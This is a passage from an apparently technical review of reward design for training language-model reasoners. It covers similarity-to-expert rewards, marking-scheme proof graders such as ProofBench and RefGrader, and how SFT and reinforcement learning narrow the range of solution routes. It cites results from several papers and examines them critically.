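| Reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
| Reward for similarity, whole solution | 25.9 |
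| Reward for similarity, step by step | 27.6 |
| Step-by-step similarity, then final answer | 28.3 |

These results suggest that a reward that penalizes correct alternatives can do better than one that accepts them. The final-answer reward treats every route equally, yet it barely changed the model's performance. Even whole-solution similarity, which has the same flaw as the table of expressions, did slightly better. How a method imitates the expert also matters, since SFT used the same expert solutions and made the model much worse.

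The size of the advantage is less certain. Deng and colleagues report an average of 27.6 for the stepwise reward, but the seven scores they list average 26.9. (The averages in the other rows match their scores.) Three of the seven scores come from a single attempt at each problem in small competition sets, where solving one more problem in a set of 30 raises the overall average by about 0.5. They also averaged 32 attempts per problem on the same three competitions. By that steadier measure, the stepwise reward led the final-answer reward by only 0.4 points, 23.9 to 23.5.

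It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from similarity. Deng and colleagues tested an earlier method, R³, that also starts the policy from part of the expert's solution but rewards only the final answer. Training begins near the end of the solution, where the answer is easy to reach, and works backward. R³ scored 26.6, close to the stepwise reward's score, especially if the correct figure for that is 26.9. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting partway along the expert's route. The gain also depended heavily on a filter that discards uninformative prompts. Without it, stepwise similarity scored 24.7, practically no better than the untrained model. The final-answer baseline had a similar filter.

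The method also worked on software repair, where a step is a command such as a file search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied 5,000 expert solutions, which people or programs had checked for correctness. Given the files that needed changes, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the issues in a standard benchmark, up from 5.8% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, an SFT model built on the same base, fixed 8.4%, but it learned from different data, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the reward.

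### Why an unfair reward can still help

Penalizing correct solutions that differ from the expert's does harm only when the policy produces such solutions, so it does no harm on problems the policy never solves. On those problems, a final-answer reward gives every sample 0, so all the GRPO advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

Suppose a weak policy tries the 24 puzzle and writes `3*(6+4+2)` and `2+3+4+6`, which equal 36 and 15. A verifier gives both 0. The similarity reward gives them 0.89 and 0.38, so training moves the policy toward the first expression, which is one sign away from a correct answer. Like the discriminator reward, the similarity reward is most useful while most attempts fail.

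The expert's prefix also reduces the penalty on other routes. Once a solution has paired 1 with 19 and 3 with 17, the obvious next step is to count the pairs, and few sensible continuations would switch to squaring 10. After `3*(6+4`, the only number left is 2, and only subtracting it or dividing 4 by it gives 24. The policy therefore has a much narrower choice at each of these steps than at the start of a problem, so most of the penalty should fall on the first step and on later steps where the route branches.

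The drawback is that the policy gets little practice in continuing its own routes. During training, the earlier steps always come from the expert and are always good, but on a new problem the policy has to build on its own earlier steps, which may be unusual or wrong. Bunel and colleagues describe the same mismatch in SFT, where it is known as *exposure bias*. Stepwise similarity reduces this mismatch within a step, because the policy writes the whole step itself, but not between steps.

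These points suggest using similarity early and correctness later, and that order produced the best result in the table. Not every kind of imitation works as the first stage, though, since SFT followed by the same final-answer reward reached only 17.4, well below the untrained model. SFT probably moved the policy so far from its own way of solving problems that the later reward could not correct it, whereas the similarity reward only favored some of the policy's own solutions over others.

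Deng and colleagues note two further conditions. The expert's solution has to divide cleanly into steps, which may not be possible for tasks that depend on overall judgment. The policy also has to be competent enough at the start for some of its attempts to resemble the expert's more closely than others do. They leave the effect of other similarity measures to future work.

### Looser comparisons

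Comparing less of the solution can reduce the penalty on alternatives. *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains models that alternate between thinking, running Python code and reading its output. The reward uses the same 2M/T formula, with the expert's earlier steps as context. It scores the code and the final answer but not the thoughts. He, Ding and colleagues intend this to allow different ways of thinking as long as they lead to the correct executable result.

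But the formula compares the code's text, not its result, so program aliasing is a problem again. Suppose the expert sums the odd numbers from 1 to 19 with `sum(range(1,20,2))`. The code `sum(range(1,19,2))` stops one term too soon and gives 81, yet it scores 0.89. Squaring 10 with `10**2` gives the right answer but scores 0.17 or 0.26, depending on the order in which the texts are compared. The method has a Python interpreter, so a reward could compare outputs instead, at least for steps where the output matters.

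Adding this reward after SFT improved most results. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 70.4% to 84.7%. But accuracy on AMC23, a smaller competition set, fell from 68.1% to 64.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 35.0% to 30.0%. These comparisons are with the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether a final-answer reward on the same problems would have done better.

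The *Path Faithfulness Reward* drops the comparison of text altogether. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, ask instead whether the policy's reasoning so far makes the rest of a reference solution more probable. The reference does not come from an expert. The policy receives the question with its correct answer and writes several explanations, and the method keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable. It then divides a new attempt into steps. For every step i except the last, the reward is

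rᵢ = max over t of [log π(sₜ | q, pᵢ) − log π(sₜ | q, masked pᵢ)],

where q is the question, pᵢ is the attempt up to step i, and sₜ is the reference from its step t to the end. The second term subtracts the probability that the policy gives to the same ending when it cannot see the attempt. This prevents high rewards for endings that are probable anyway. The last step earns a reward for making the correct answer probable, and later steps count more than earlier ones.

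This lets an attempt use different wording and, to some extent, a different route. An attempt that squares 10 does little to raise the probability of "3 + 17 = 20", but it may well raise that of the reference's closing line, "so the sum is 100". The attempt can get credit for this because the formula takes the best value over all endings. Attempts that follow the reference's route can probably still get a higher reward, since they can raise the probability of a longer ending.

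Zhong and colleagues protect correct but unusual solutions mainly by using this reward only when no attempt in the group is correct. If any attempt is correct, the whole group gets an outcome reward instead. A correct solution that takes an unusual route therefore never scores lower than a wrong one that follows the reference, provided that the outcome test recognizes it as correct. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark that requires some counting and arithmetic, accuracy was 70.7% with the path reward and 68.4% without it. When the method picked the reference at random from the policy's explanations, accuracy fell to 66.2%, so using a poor reference was worse than omitting the path reward.

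In *Prototype Entropy Alignment*, Pan, Chen and colleagues compare only where in a solution the model is uncertain, so even the content of the steps can differ from the expert's. For each expert solution, they take the 20% of tokens with the highest next-token entropy and count how many fall in each tenth of the text. They group the resulting profiles into 15 clusters and call the average profile of each cluster a *prototype*. A policy's solution gets a good reward if its profile is close to a prototype. If its profile is far from every prototype, a separate reward model scores the solution. If the score is high, the solution gets a fixed reward for novelty, and its profile can help to form new prototypes. If the score is low, the solution gets a penalty that grows with its profile's distance from the nearest prototype.

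Two correct solutions that take different routes can have the same profile, so this reward need not favor the expert's route, but a wrong solution can have that profile too. Used alone, the reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AMC23 from 42.3% to 40.3%. A reward for correct answers raised it to 45.8%, and the two together raised it to 48.7%. The similarity reward did better with a model that already specialized in long reasoning, raising its accuracy on AIME problems from 47.1% to 55.3%, while the reward for correct answers had almost no effect. The prototypes had to be updated. When Pan and colleagues kept the original 15 fixed, the policy's reward kept rising during training while its accuracy collapsed.

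## Graders that hold one reference solution

A text-comparison formula cannot recognize that two different steps serve the same purpose, but a language model might. It can read the problem, a new proof and the expert's reference solution, then follow the new argument and use the reference only as a guide to what a complete proof needs. But many such graders work from a *marking scheme*, a list of steps that earn points, which a model usually writes from the reference. A correct proof that takes a different route can therefore still lose points.

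The main tests come from competition mathematics, where many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare.

### From reference solution to reward

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset for testing such graders. It has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 proofs, three per problem, written by the models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

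Gemini 2.5 Pro first reads the problem and the reference solution and writes a marking scheme. The scheme contains checkpoints worth 7 points in total, a list of observations that earn no points, and deductions for typical mistakes. A grader model then reads the problem, the scheme, the proof and sometimes the reference solution, and returns a score with an explanation.

That score can serve directly as a reward. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy this way on about 5,000 problems. The policy writes 16 proofs for each problem, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scores them against a marking scheme, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. Because the scheme gives partial credit, the policy can learn from a problem even if none of its proofs is complete.

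Suppose a problem asks for a proof that 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 19 = 100, and the reference solution pairs the numbers. A grading scheme based on that solution might give 3 points for forming pairs that sum to 20, 2 for showing that there are five pairs, and 2 for reaching 100. Another proof shows by induction that the first n odd numbers sum to n², notes that 19 is the tenth odd number, and squares 10. This proof has no pairs, so a literal grader might give it only the last 2 points. A flexible grader would give it all 7, accepting the induction as the main idea and counting the terms as equivalent to counting the pairs.

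| Proof | Literal score | GRPO advantage | Flexible score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, complete | 7 | +1.30 | 7 | +0.79 |
| "Five pairs of 20, so 110" | 5 | +0.56 | 5 | +0.09 |
| Squaring, complete | 2 | −0.56 | 7 | +0.79 |
| No progress | 0 | −1.30 | 0 | −1.66 |

Training on literal scores makes the flawed pairing proof more likely and the correct squaring proof less likely, much as the similarity reward did in the 24 puzzle.

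### Where a valid alternative loses points

Real schemes have checkpoints like these. The experts who reviewed schemes for Ma and colleagues said partial credit typically followed the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the official human-written scheme gave partial credit for the strength of the bound a student proved, while the generated scheme gave it for steps in the official solution. The instructions for writing schemes call for a separate list of checkpoints for each legitimate approach, but a model that has seen one solution may miss the others.

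ProofBench's grading scheme for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives 2 points for a complete proof of a lemma by Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. Both proofs appear in the reference solution. A proof from Newton's inequalities would also be valid, but it doesn't fit the scheme's wording.

Deductions can cause the same problem. The polynomial scheme caps the score at 6 if a proof does not justify reducing the problem to a special case. A proof that handles the general case directly has no reduction to justify, but a grader that follows the scheme literally might apply the cap anyway.

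Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, reduce the dependence on one route by collecting many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Their grader works in five steps:

1. It groups the forum solutions by their main ideas.
2. It finds the group that best matches the new proof.
3. It breaks a solution from that group into main steps and smaller ones.
4. It divides 7 points among the main steps.
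5. It checks the new proof for errors and for contradictions with the reference, then gives a score.

This should help with any route that someone on the forum has tried. But the matching step has to assign each proof to one of the existing groups, so a new kind of proof still gets a scheme written for another route.

RefGrader has four rules for a main step that differs from the reference. The step must open up the problem in an equivalent way, the steps after it must still follow, it must not contradict facts in the reference, and its justification must be complete. An incomplete alternative earns nothing, even if its central idea is right, while an incomplete step on the reference route can earn part of its points. In training, a policy that half-finishes both kinds of proof would get credit only for the reference route, and might stop trying the alternative before completing it.

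Two correct proofs cannot contradict each other, but a grader that requires consistency with the reference can still mistake a difference for a contradiction. RefGrader's instructions require it to flag different values for the same quantity. If the pairing proof uses n for the five pairs and the squaring proof uses n for the ten terms, a careless grader would flag a conflict. A flawed reference would be a worse problem. The instructions for grouping forum posts call for keeping attempts that may be incorrect, but the grading instructions describe the reference as guaranteed correct.

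*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-Bench, whose automatic proof grader also favors anticipated routes when a proof is unfinished. The grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a reference solution and guidelines for each problem and gives 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Partial results that the guidelines don't mention generally earn 0.

### What the reference adds to accuracy

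Despite these problems, graders agree much more closely with experts when they have a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders on ProofBench, varying the context they were given. The table shows the average difference between the models' scores and the experts', in points.

| Grader | No context | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
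| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme accounts for most of the improvement, and the reference seems to add little once a model has turned it into a scheme. Adding the reference to the scheme reduced the error only for o3, and that reduction may be due to the instructions, which were stricter when the grader had the scheme alone. With both documents and strict instructions, o3's error was 1.10, slightly worse than with the scheme alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also did slightly worse with both.

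Much of the benefit of giving the grader a reference solution and grading scheme comes from catching bad proofs. Without them, o3 scored proofs an average of 0.92 points too high. It gave one proof of a Putnam competition problem full marks, but only 1 point when it had the reference and scheme, because it then detected that a key inequality could fail.

On proofs that scored 5 to 7, however, o3 gave an average of 0.8 points more with the reference and scheme than without them. If this context often led o3 to reject good proofs, these scores would probably have fallen. But if most good proofs in ProofBench follow the reference route, the average is weak evidence of how o3 grades good proofs that take a different one.

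Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. On 90 proofs of problems from IMO shortlists, the average error was 1.76 points without a reference, 1.58 with a matched reference, and 1.26 with both a matched reference and a grading scheme. On proofs from the website MathArena, the errors were 2.32, 2.27 and 1.49. Giving more points for ideas that are harder to find reduced the errors further, to 1.19 and 1.33. None of their variants used a poorly matched reference, so it's unclear how much the matching itself helped.

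The experts' scores may also be biased toward the reference route. In ProofBench, the experts and the graders used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues had the model that wrote these schemes write new ones from the same instructions, o3's grading error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, so part of its accuracy came from sharing a scheme with the experts. Ma and colleagues told the experts to credit valid alternatives and not to treat the scheme as a rigid checklist, which should limit the bias but may not remove it.

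### Evidence on unusual proofs

Luong and colleagues say their grader is sometimes "overly punitive for unconventional yet correct solutions". In their example, a model solved a problem by a method that neither the reference nor the guidelines anticipated. Its main lemma was false as stated because it omitted the condition that a certain line segment has a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution worked. A human grader gave the solution 6 points out of 7, but the automatic grader marked all of it wrong. Because the proof did contain an error, this is an imperfect example of the penalty. It still shows that a grader with no checkpoints for a method can reject a whole solution over an error for which a human would deduct 1 point.

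The same grader's average scores for 14 public models correlated with human averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. These correlations are high partly because each average covers 30 problems, which smooths out mistakes in the individual proof scores that training uses.

Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best grader, which takes the median of five scores by o3, had made large errors. Some proofs scored too high because their structure closely matched the grading scheme, even though a central claim was false. Others scored too low because the grader penalized abandoned early attempts, counted one flaw twice or demanded trivial details. They do not list unfamiliar methods as a cause, which is mildly reassuring about o3. But in one of their cases, a valid approach with coordinates lost most of its credit because of a mislabeled point.

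None of these four papers reports a separate error rate for correct proofs that take a different route from the reference, and the overall error can't be used instead. If 5% of proofs were correct but unusual and each lost 6 points, the average error would rise by only 0.3 points. The reference and scheme together reduced o3's error by 0.72, so a grader could become more accurate overall while scoring these proofs much less accurately.

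Luong and colleagues note that olympiad marking schemes usually cover the one or two most common approaches, and that few solutions fall completely outside them. A bias against those few may matter little in contests, but in training the policy learns from the grader's scores, so even a small bias can build up. A direct test would take several correct proofs of each problem, write a marking scheme from each one, and grade every proof with every scheme. A fair grader would not give a proof a lower score when the scheme came from a different proof. RefGrader's groups of forum solutions would be a good source of proofs.

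### Mapping steps to equivalent checkpoints

The usual remedy is to instruct the grader to accept other valid methods. In the flexible version by Ma and colleagues, if a proof uses a different valid method, the grader matches each step to the checkpoint with the same logical role and awards that checkpoint's points. It must not penalize a different order, different lemmas or a correct shortcut. It deducts points for a fault only if the proof contains it, and it ignores missing steps that the proof's method does not need.

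This works well for the squaring proof, which has a step matching every checkpoint. Grading is harder when another method solves the problem in one step or divides the work differently, because the grader then has to judge how much of the scheme that method replaces.

Ma and colleagues compared the flexible instructions with strict ones that tell the grader to follow the scheme, and included the reference solution in both. *Kendall's tau* measures how closely the grader's ranking of each problem's proofs matches the experts' ranking, and higher is better.

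| Grader | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Tau, flexible | Tau, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. A simpler possible explanation is that some graders were already too generous. Strict instructions lowered all three graders' average scores by 0.30 to 0.37 points, which helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, because they had been too generous, but hurt o3, which had not been. All three graders ranked proofs better with flexible instructions, and a uniform shift in scores would not affect rankings. This favors flexibility in training, because GRPO compares proofs of the same problem. But the comparison covers all proofs together, so it does not test whether the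 mapping works on proofs that use other methods.

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result when they chose a grader for QED-Nano. They used 438 human-graded proofs of 22 problems and subtracted each problem's average score before measuring the error, so general leniency did not count as error. GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.43 with flexible instructions and 1.21 with strict ones, the lowest of five versions. GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than o3 and may be less able to judge which steps are equivalent. In a separate test, adding a reference proof to the grading scheme slightly reduced agreement with Gemini 3 Pro's scores, so they left the proof out.

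Training probably used the strict instructions, which are inconsistent about other methods. They keep the rule about mapping steps to equivalent checkpoints, but they also require an automatic penalty for any omitted step of the scheme, which the flexible version forbids when the other method doesn't need that step. The squaring proof omits the pairs, so a grader could apply either rule to it.

Reinforcement learning with this grader, after supervised fine-tuning, raised the policy's score from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-Bench's proof problems. Gemini 3 Pro graded both tests with similar materials, so it might share any bias this grader has against unusual proofs. A human evaluator who checked a sample agreed with Gemini on most problems.

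The evaluator also noticed that QED-Nano strongly tends to use heavy computation in geometry. Official olympiad solutions often avoid such computation, so the grader probably did not force the policy to follow them closely. Qu and colleagues suspect that the tendency reflects the style of reasoning that current reinforcement learning favors, but they did not compare the policy's solution routes before and after training.

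## How the range of solutions narrows, and what widens it

Testing whether training changed the routes a policy takes, such as QED-Nano's preference for computation in geometry, requires a rule for when two solutions count as different. The usual diversity measures mostly capture differences other than the route.

### What counts as a different solution

Pass@k is the most common measure. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that this chance depends only on p and not on how the correct attempts differ. A policy that always sums the odd numbers by pairing has the same pass@k as an equally accurate policy that sometimes squares 10.

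Variety does affect pass@k when different problems need different methods. A policy that always uses one method never solves the problems that need another, however many samples it gets, while a policy that varies its method can solve both. A fall in pass@k at large k therefore suggests that a policy has lost something useful, but a stable pass@k is much weaker evidence that it has kept its variety of routes.

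Rath and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K using either GRPO with a reward for correct answers or *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which applies SFT to the model's own correct solutions (here, the shortest one for each problem).

| Measure | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distinct answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Share of three-word sequences that are distinct, correct solutions only | 0.44 | 0.51 |
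| Pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

Pass@8 and pass@32 are practically the same for both methods, although the number of distinct answers rose for one and fell for the other. That number is a poor measure of how many different routes a model takes. Each GSM8K problem has one right answer, so a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers to add to the count. The comparison of three-word sequences avoids this problem because it covers only correct solutions, but it measures wording rather than reasoning.

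*Embedding distance* is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

The *Vendi score* turns these similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. For n outputs, one puts the pairwise similarities in an n-by-n matrix, divides it by n, and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ. The score is

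exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score equals 1 if all the outputs are identical and n, the number of outputs, if they have nothing in common. Eight copies of one text and eight copies of an unrelated one score 2. But sixteen slightly different texts, with a similarity of 0.88 between every pair, score 1.9. A score near 2 could therefore mean that the outputs take two different routes or that they are sixteen slightly different versions of one route.

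The most direct method is to ask people. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that two correct solutions take different *approaches* if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint (coordinates or classical geometry, for example). An approach is broader than a route, since two solutions can use the same strategy but different steps.

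Two annotators labeled each of 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 64. Lee and colleagues settled the other 16. For larger experiments they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge, which matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs. It got two of the 64 agreed pairs wrong, and therefore 10 of the 16 on which the annotators had disagreed. The judge seems reliable for clear differences in approach but not for borderline ones.

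Embedding distance and word overlap disagreed with the human labels in both directions. They understated real differences, because correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach. They also overstated differences in wording. After Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions with changes as slight as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach measured further apart than solutions with different approaches. In tests on sets of four solutions, automatic measures could usually tell one approach from two, but they did much worse at telling two from three.

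### From one recorded solution to a narrow policy

Suppose a policy sums the odd numbers by pairing 50% of the time, by adding in order 30% of the time, and by squaring 10 the other 20%. The recorded solution uses pairing. Each training pass over it makes pairing more likely and the other two routes less likely, and the SFT loss keeps falling until pairing reaches 100%. If training stops with pairing at 98%, adding in order at 1.5%, and squaring at 0.5%, the policy's entropy over the three routes will have fallen from 1.03 nats to 0.11.

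Reinforcement learning comes next, with eight samples per problem. The chance that at least one of the eight uses the squaring rule would have been 83% before SFT, but is now 4%. Even a reward that treats all three routes equally can make squaring more common only if the policy samples it, which now rarely happens.

This example makes SFT look slightly worse than it is, because SFT can teach a policy roughly the expert's mix of routes if the data is large and varied enough. Narrowing should be worst when the expert consistently takes the same route and training repeats the same solutions many times.

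### Diversity at each stage of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this process in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model:

- *Think* starts with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models.
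- *Instruct* continues from Think's SFT checkpoint, with SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources.
- *RL-Zero* skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Think and Instruct are then trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

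| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and on GSM8K it ended at 1.3. But a measure of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose, so the trained models were expressing much the same content in varied words.

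The largest losses of diversity came from SFT, but they depended on the data. Instruct's second round of SFT started from the narrowed Think checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of what was lost, probably because its examples came from more sources. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this result suggests that more sources help but isn't a controlled test of how many experts are needed.

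Some of the lost diversity was also just mistakes, since the base model solves GSM8K problems only about half the time and its wrong answers add unwanted variety. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 57% to 64% of the drop on mathematics tasks remained. The Vendi score for correct outputs was 1.7 in the base model and between 1.3 and 1.6 in the trained models on most of the tasks with checkable answers. The real narrowing may be larger, because the score tends to rise with the number of outputs and the trained models had more correct ones to compare (about 15 out of 16 on GSM8K, versus about 8.5 for the base model).

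RL-Zero's 93% needs a similar correction because its versions solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The comparison is fairer on a set of algebra problems where the mathematics version of RL-Zero was about as accurate as Think with its reasoning switched off (49%). RL-Zero's correct outputs there were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

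None of this measures routes directly. Karouzos and colleagues removed Think's reasoning before comparing its outputs, so their figures measure variety in the final write-ups. The reasoning behind those write-ups may have been either more or less varied.

### More entropy lost than accuracy requires

A policy that stops making mistakes has to lose some entropy. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, calculated how much. They used tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, in which a search program can list the best moves in any position. Suppose a position has n legal moves, of which k are optimal, and the policy plays an optimal move with probability p. Its entropy in bits can be at most

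H = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The policy reaches this ceiling if it chooses evenly among the optimal moves and evenly among the others.

In a position with five legal moves, two of them optimal, a policy that plays at random is right 40% of the time and has an entropy of 2.32 bits. A policy that is right 80% of the time can have an entropy of at most 1.84 bits. If it always plays the same optimal move when it is right and the same bad move when it is wrong, its entropy is only 0.72 bits, which is 1.12 bits lower with no gain in accuracy.

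Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on optimal moves and tested it at several points during training. In most cases, its entropy dropped well below the ceiling within the first few epochs, before the model became accurate. They estimated entropy from eight samples per position, which tends to understate it, and this probably explains part of the gap.

That can't easily explain the difference between two training sets they compared, though. Both sets contained the same positions, and a position with three optimal moves appeared three times in each. One set repeated the same move in all three examples, while the other gave each optimal move once. The model that learned from all the optimal moves kept more entropy throughout training. It was about as accurate as the model that learned one move per position when it wrote out its reasoning before moving, but often less accurate when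 it moved without reasoning.

This is unusually clean evidence that recording one acceptable answer narrows a policy, because the number of training examples stays fixed. But the experiment exaggerates the narrowing that would ordinarily occur, because the program always recorded the first optimal move on its list, while a human expert would vary more. The moves are also different conclusions, like the three expressions in the 24 puzzle, so the experiment does not cover different routes to the same conclusion.

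### Rewards for correct answers narrow policies too

The range of solutions can also narrow without imitation. Lee and colleagues trained base models on mathematics problems using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no expert solutions, then counted the approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem. The average number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79 in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 in a 7-billion-parameter one.

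This is puzzling at first, since the reward is the same for every correct route. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, explain it with a model in which the policy earns the reward r but pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best policy is then

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β).

Suppose the starting policy solves the sum by pairing 20% of the time and by squaring 5% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. We again treat each route as one solution, and choose β so that a reward of 1 multiplies a solution's weight by 10. The result depends on which correct solutions appeared in the samples, because an unchecked solution gets a reward of 0.

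| Correct solutions sampled | Pairing | Squaring | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Pairing only | 71% | 2% | 27% |

Pairing stays four times as common as squaring if both routes appear, but becomes 40 times as common if squaring does not appear. With eight samples, squaring is absent 66% of the time and pairing only 17%. Common correct solutions are therefore more likely to get any reward, which Gai and colleagues call *selection bias*.

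They also describe a *reinforcement bias*, meaning that a solution's gain is proportional to its starting probability. In the first row of the table, pairing gains 42 percentage points and squaring gains 10, but the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. The reinforcement bias therefore doesn't change the mix of correct routes in this idealized model. It probably does in actual training, which takes many small steps. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe a cycle in which the policy samples common correct solutions more often, so they receive more updates and become more common still.

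Chen and colleagues argue that most of these updates are unnecessary if the aim is to solve more problems. If the policy solves a problem once in eight attempts, the problem's estimated p is 1/8 and its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the policy produces. On two sets of hard problems, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

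The argument is slightly too strong, because one success in eight can be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% produces at least one success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But the experiments support the general point. When Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. On these problems, training consists entirely of lowering the probability of the sampled wrong attempts.

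Their full method gives most of the weight to problems with few or no successes. On MATH500, it raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 75.6% and pass@256 from 96.2% to 96.6%. GRPO reached a higher pass@1, 77.5%, but its pass@256 fell to 93.0%.

Narrowing can also spread from solved problems to unsolved ones. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a policy's answers became less varied than the base model's even on problems it had never solved, which give it no direct update. Eventually, reinforcement learning had solved fewer of the training problems than the base model solved with the same number of samples. A penalty for repeating an answer within a group of eight raised the number of distinct answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems, but left it at 2.3 on solved ones. The penalty helps a policy search for an answer it hasn't found, but gives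 no credit for a second route to the same answer.

Gai and colleagues' remedy, *differential smoothing*, gives rarer correct solutions a larger bonus. It adds −γ log π(τ) to the GRPO advantage of a correct solution and reverses the sign of that term for incorrect ones. In one comparison with the base model, ordinary GRPO was 9.5 points ahead at pass@1 but 3.8 points behind at pass@8192. GRPO with differential smoothing was 12.7 points ahead at pass@1 and still 1.6 points ahead at pass@8192.

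However, the bonus depends on the probability of the exact text, so an odd phrasing of the pairing solution can earn as much as a plain statement of the squaring rule if it is equally improbable. The gains in pass@k suggest that the extra variety is useful, but they don't show that it consists of new approaches.

Gai and colleagues also found that the value of variety depends on the task. They tested a simpler bonus, which rewards entropy over all solutions, on four kinds of problem. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9 points on logic puzzles, which had an average of 1.5 distinct solutions, but raised it by 3.4 points on Countdown problems, which closely resemble the 24 puzzle and had an average of 15.7.

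These results mean that imitation accounts for only part of the narrowing, since a policy would lose some of its routes under a correctness reward anyway. SFT on single solutions removes routes earlier, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer to sample from.

### Several solutions for each problem

Recording more than one solution to a problem may not widen the range, because the additional solutions often follow the same strategy. Ju and colleagues examined 1,600 problems from OpenThought3, each with at least ten usable solutions. A language model judged that in 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy.

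They therefore select solutions with a measure called *reasoning path divergence*. A language model summarizes each solution in three to five steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. They match each step of the shorter summary to the closest step of the longer one, and the score is the average distance between matched steps. A solution and a more detailed version of it should score low, because every step of the short version has a close match in the longer one.

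Ju and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 solutions in several arrangements. The table shows results for the hardest problems in MATH500.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
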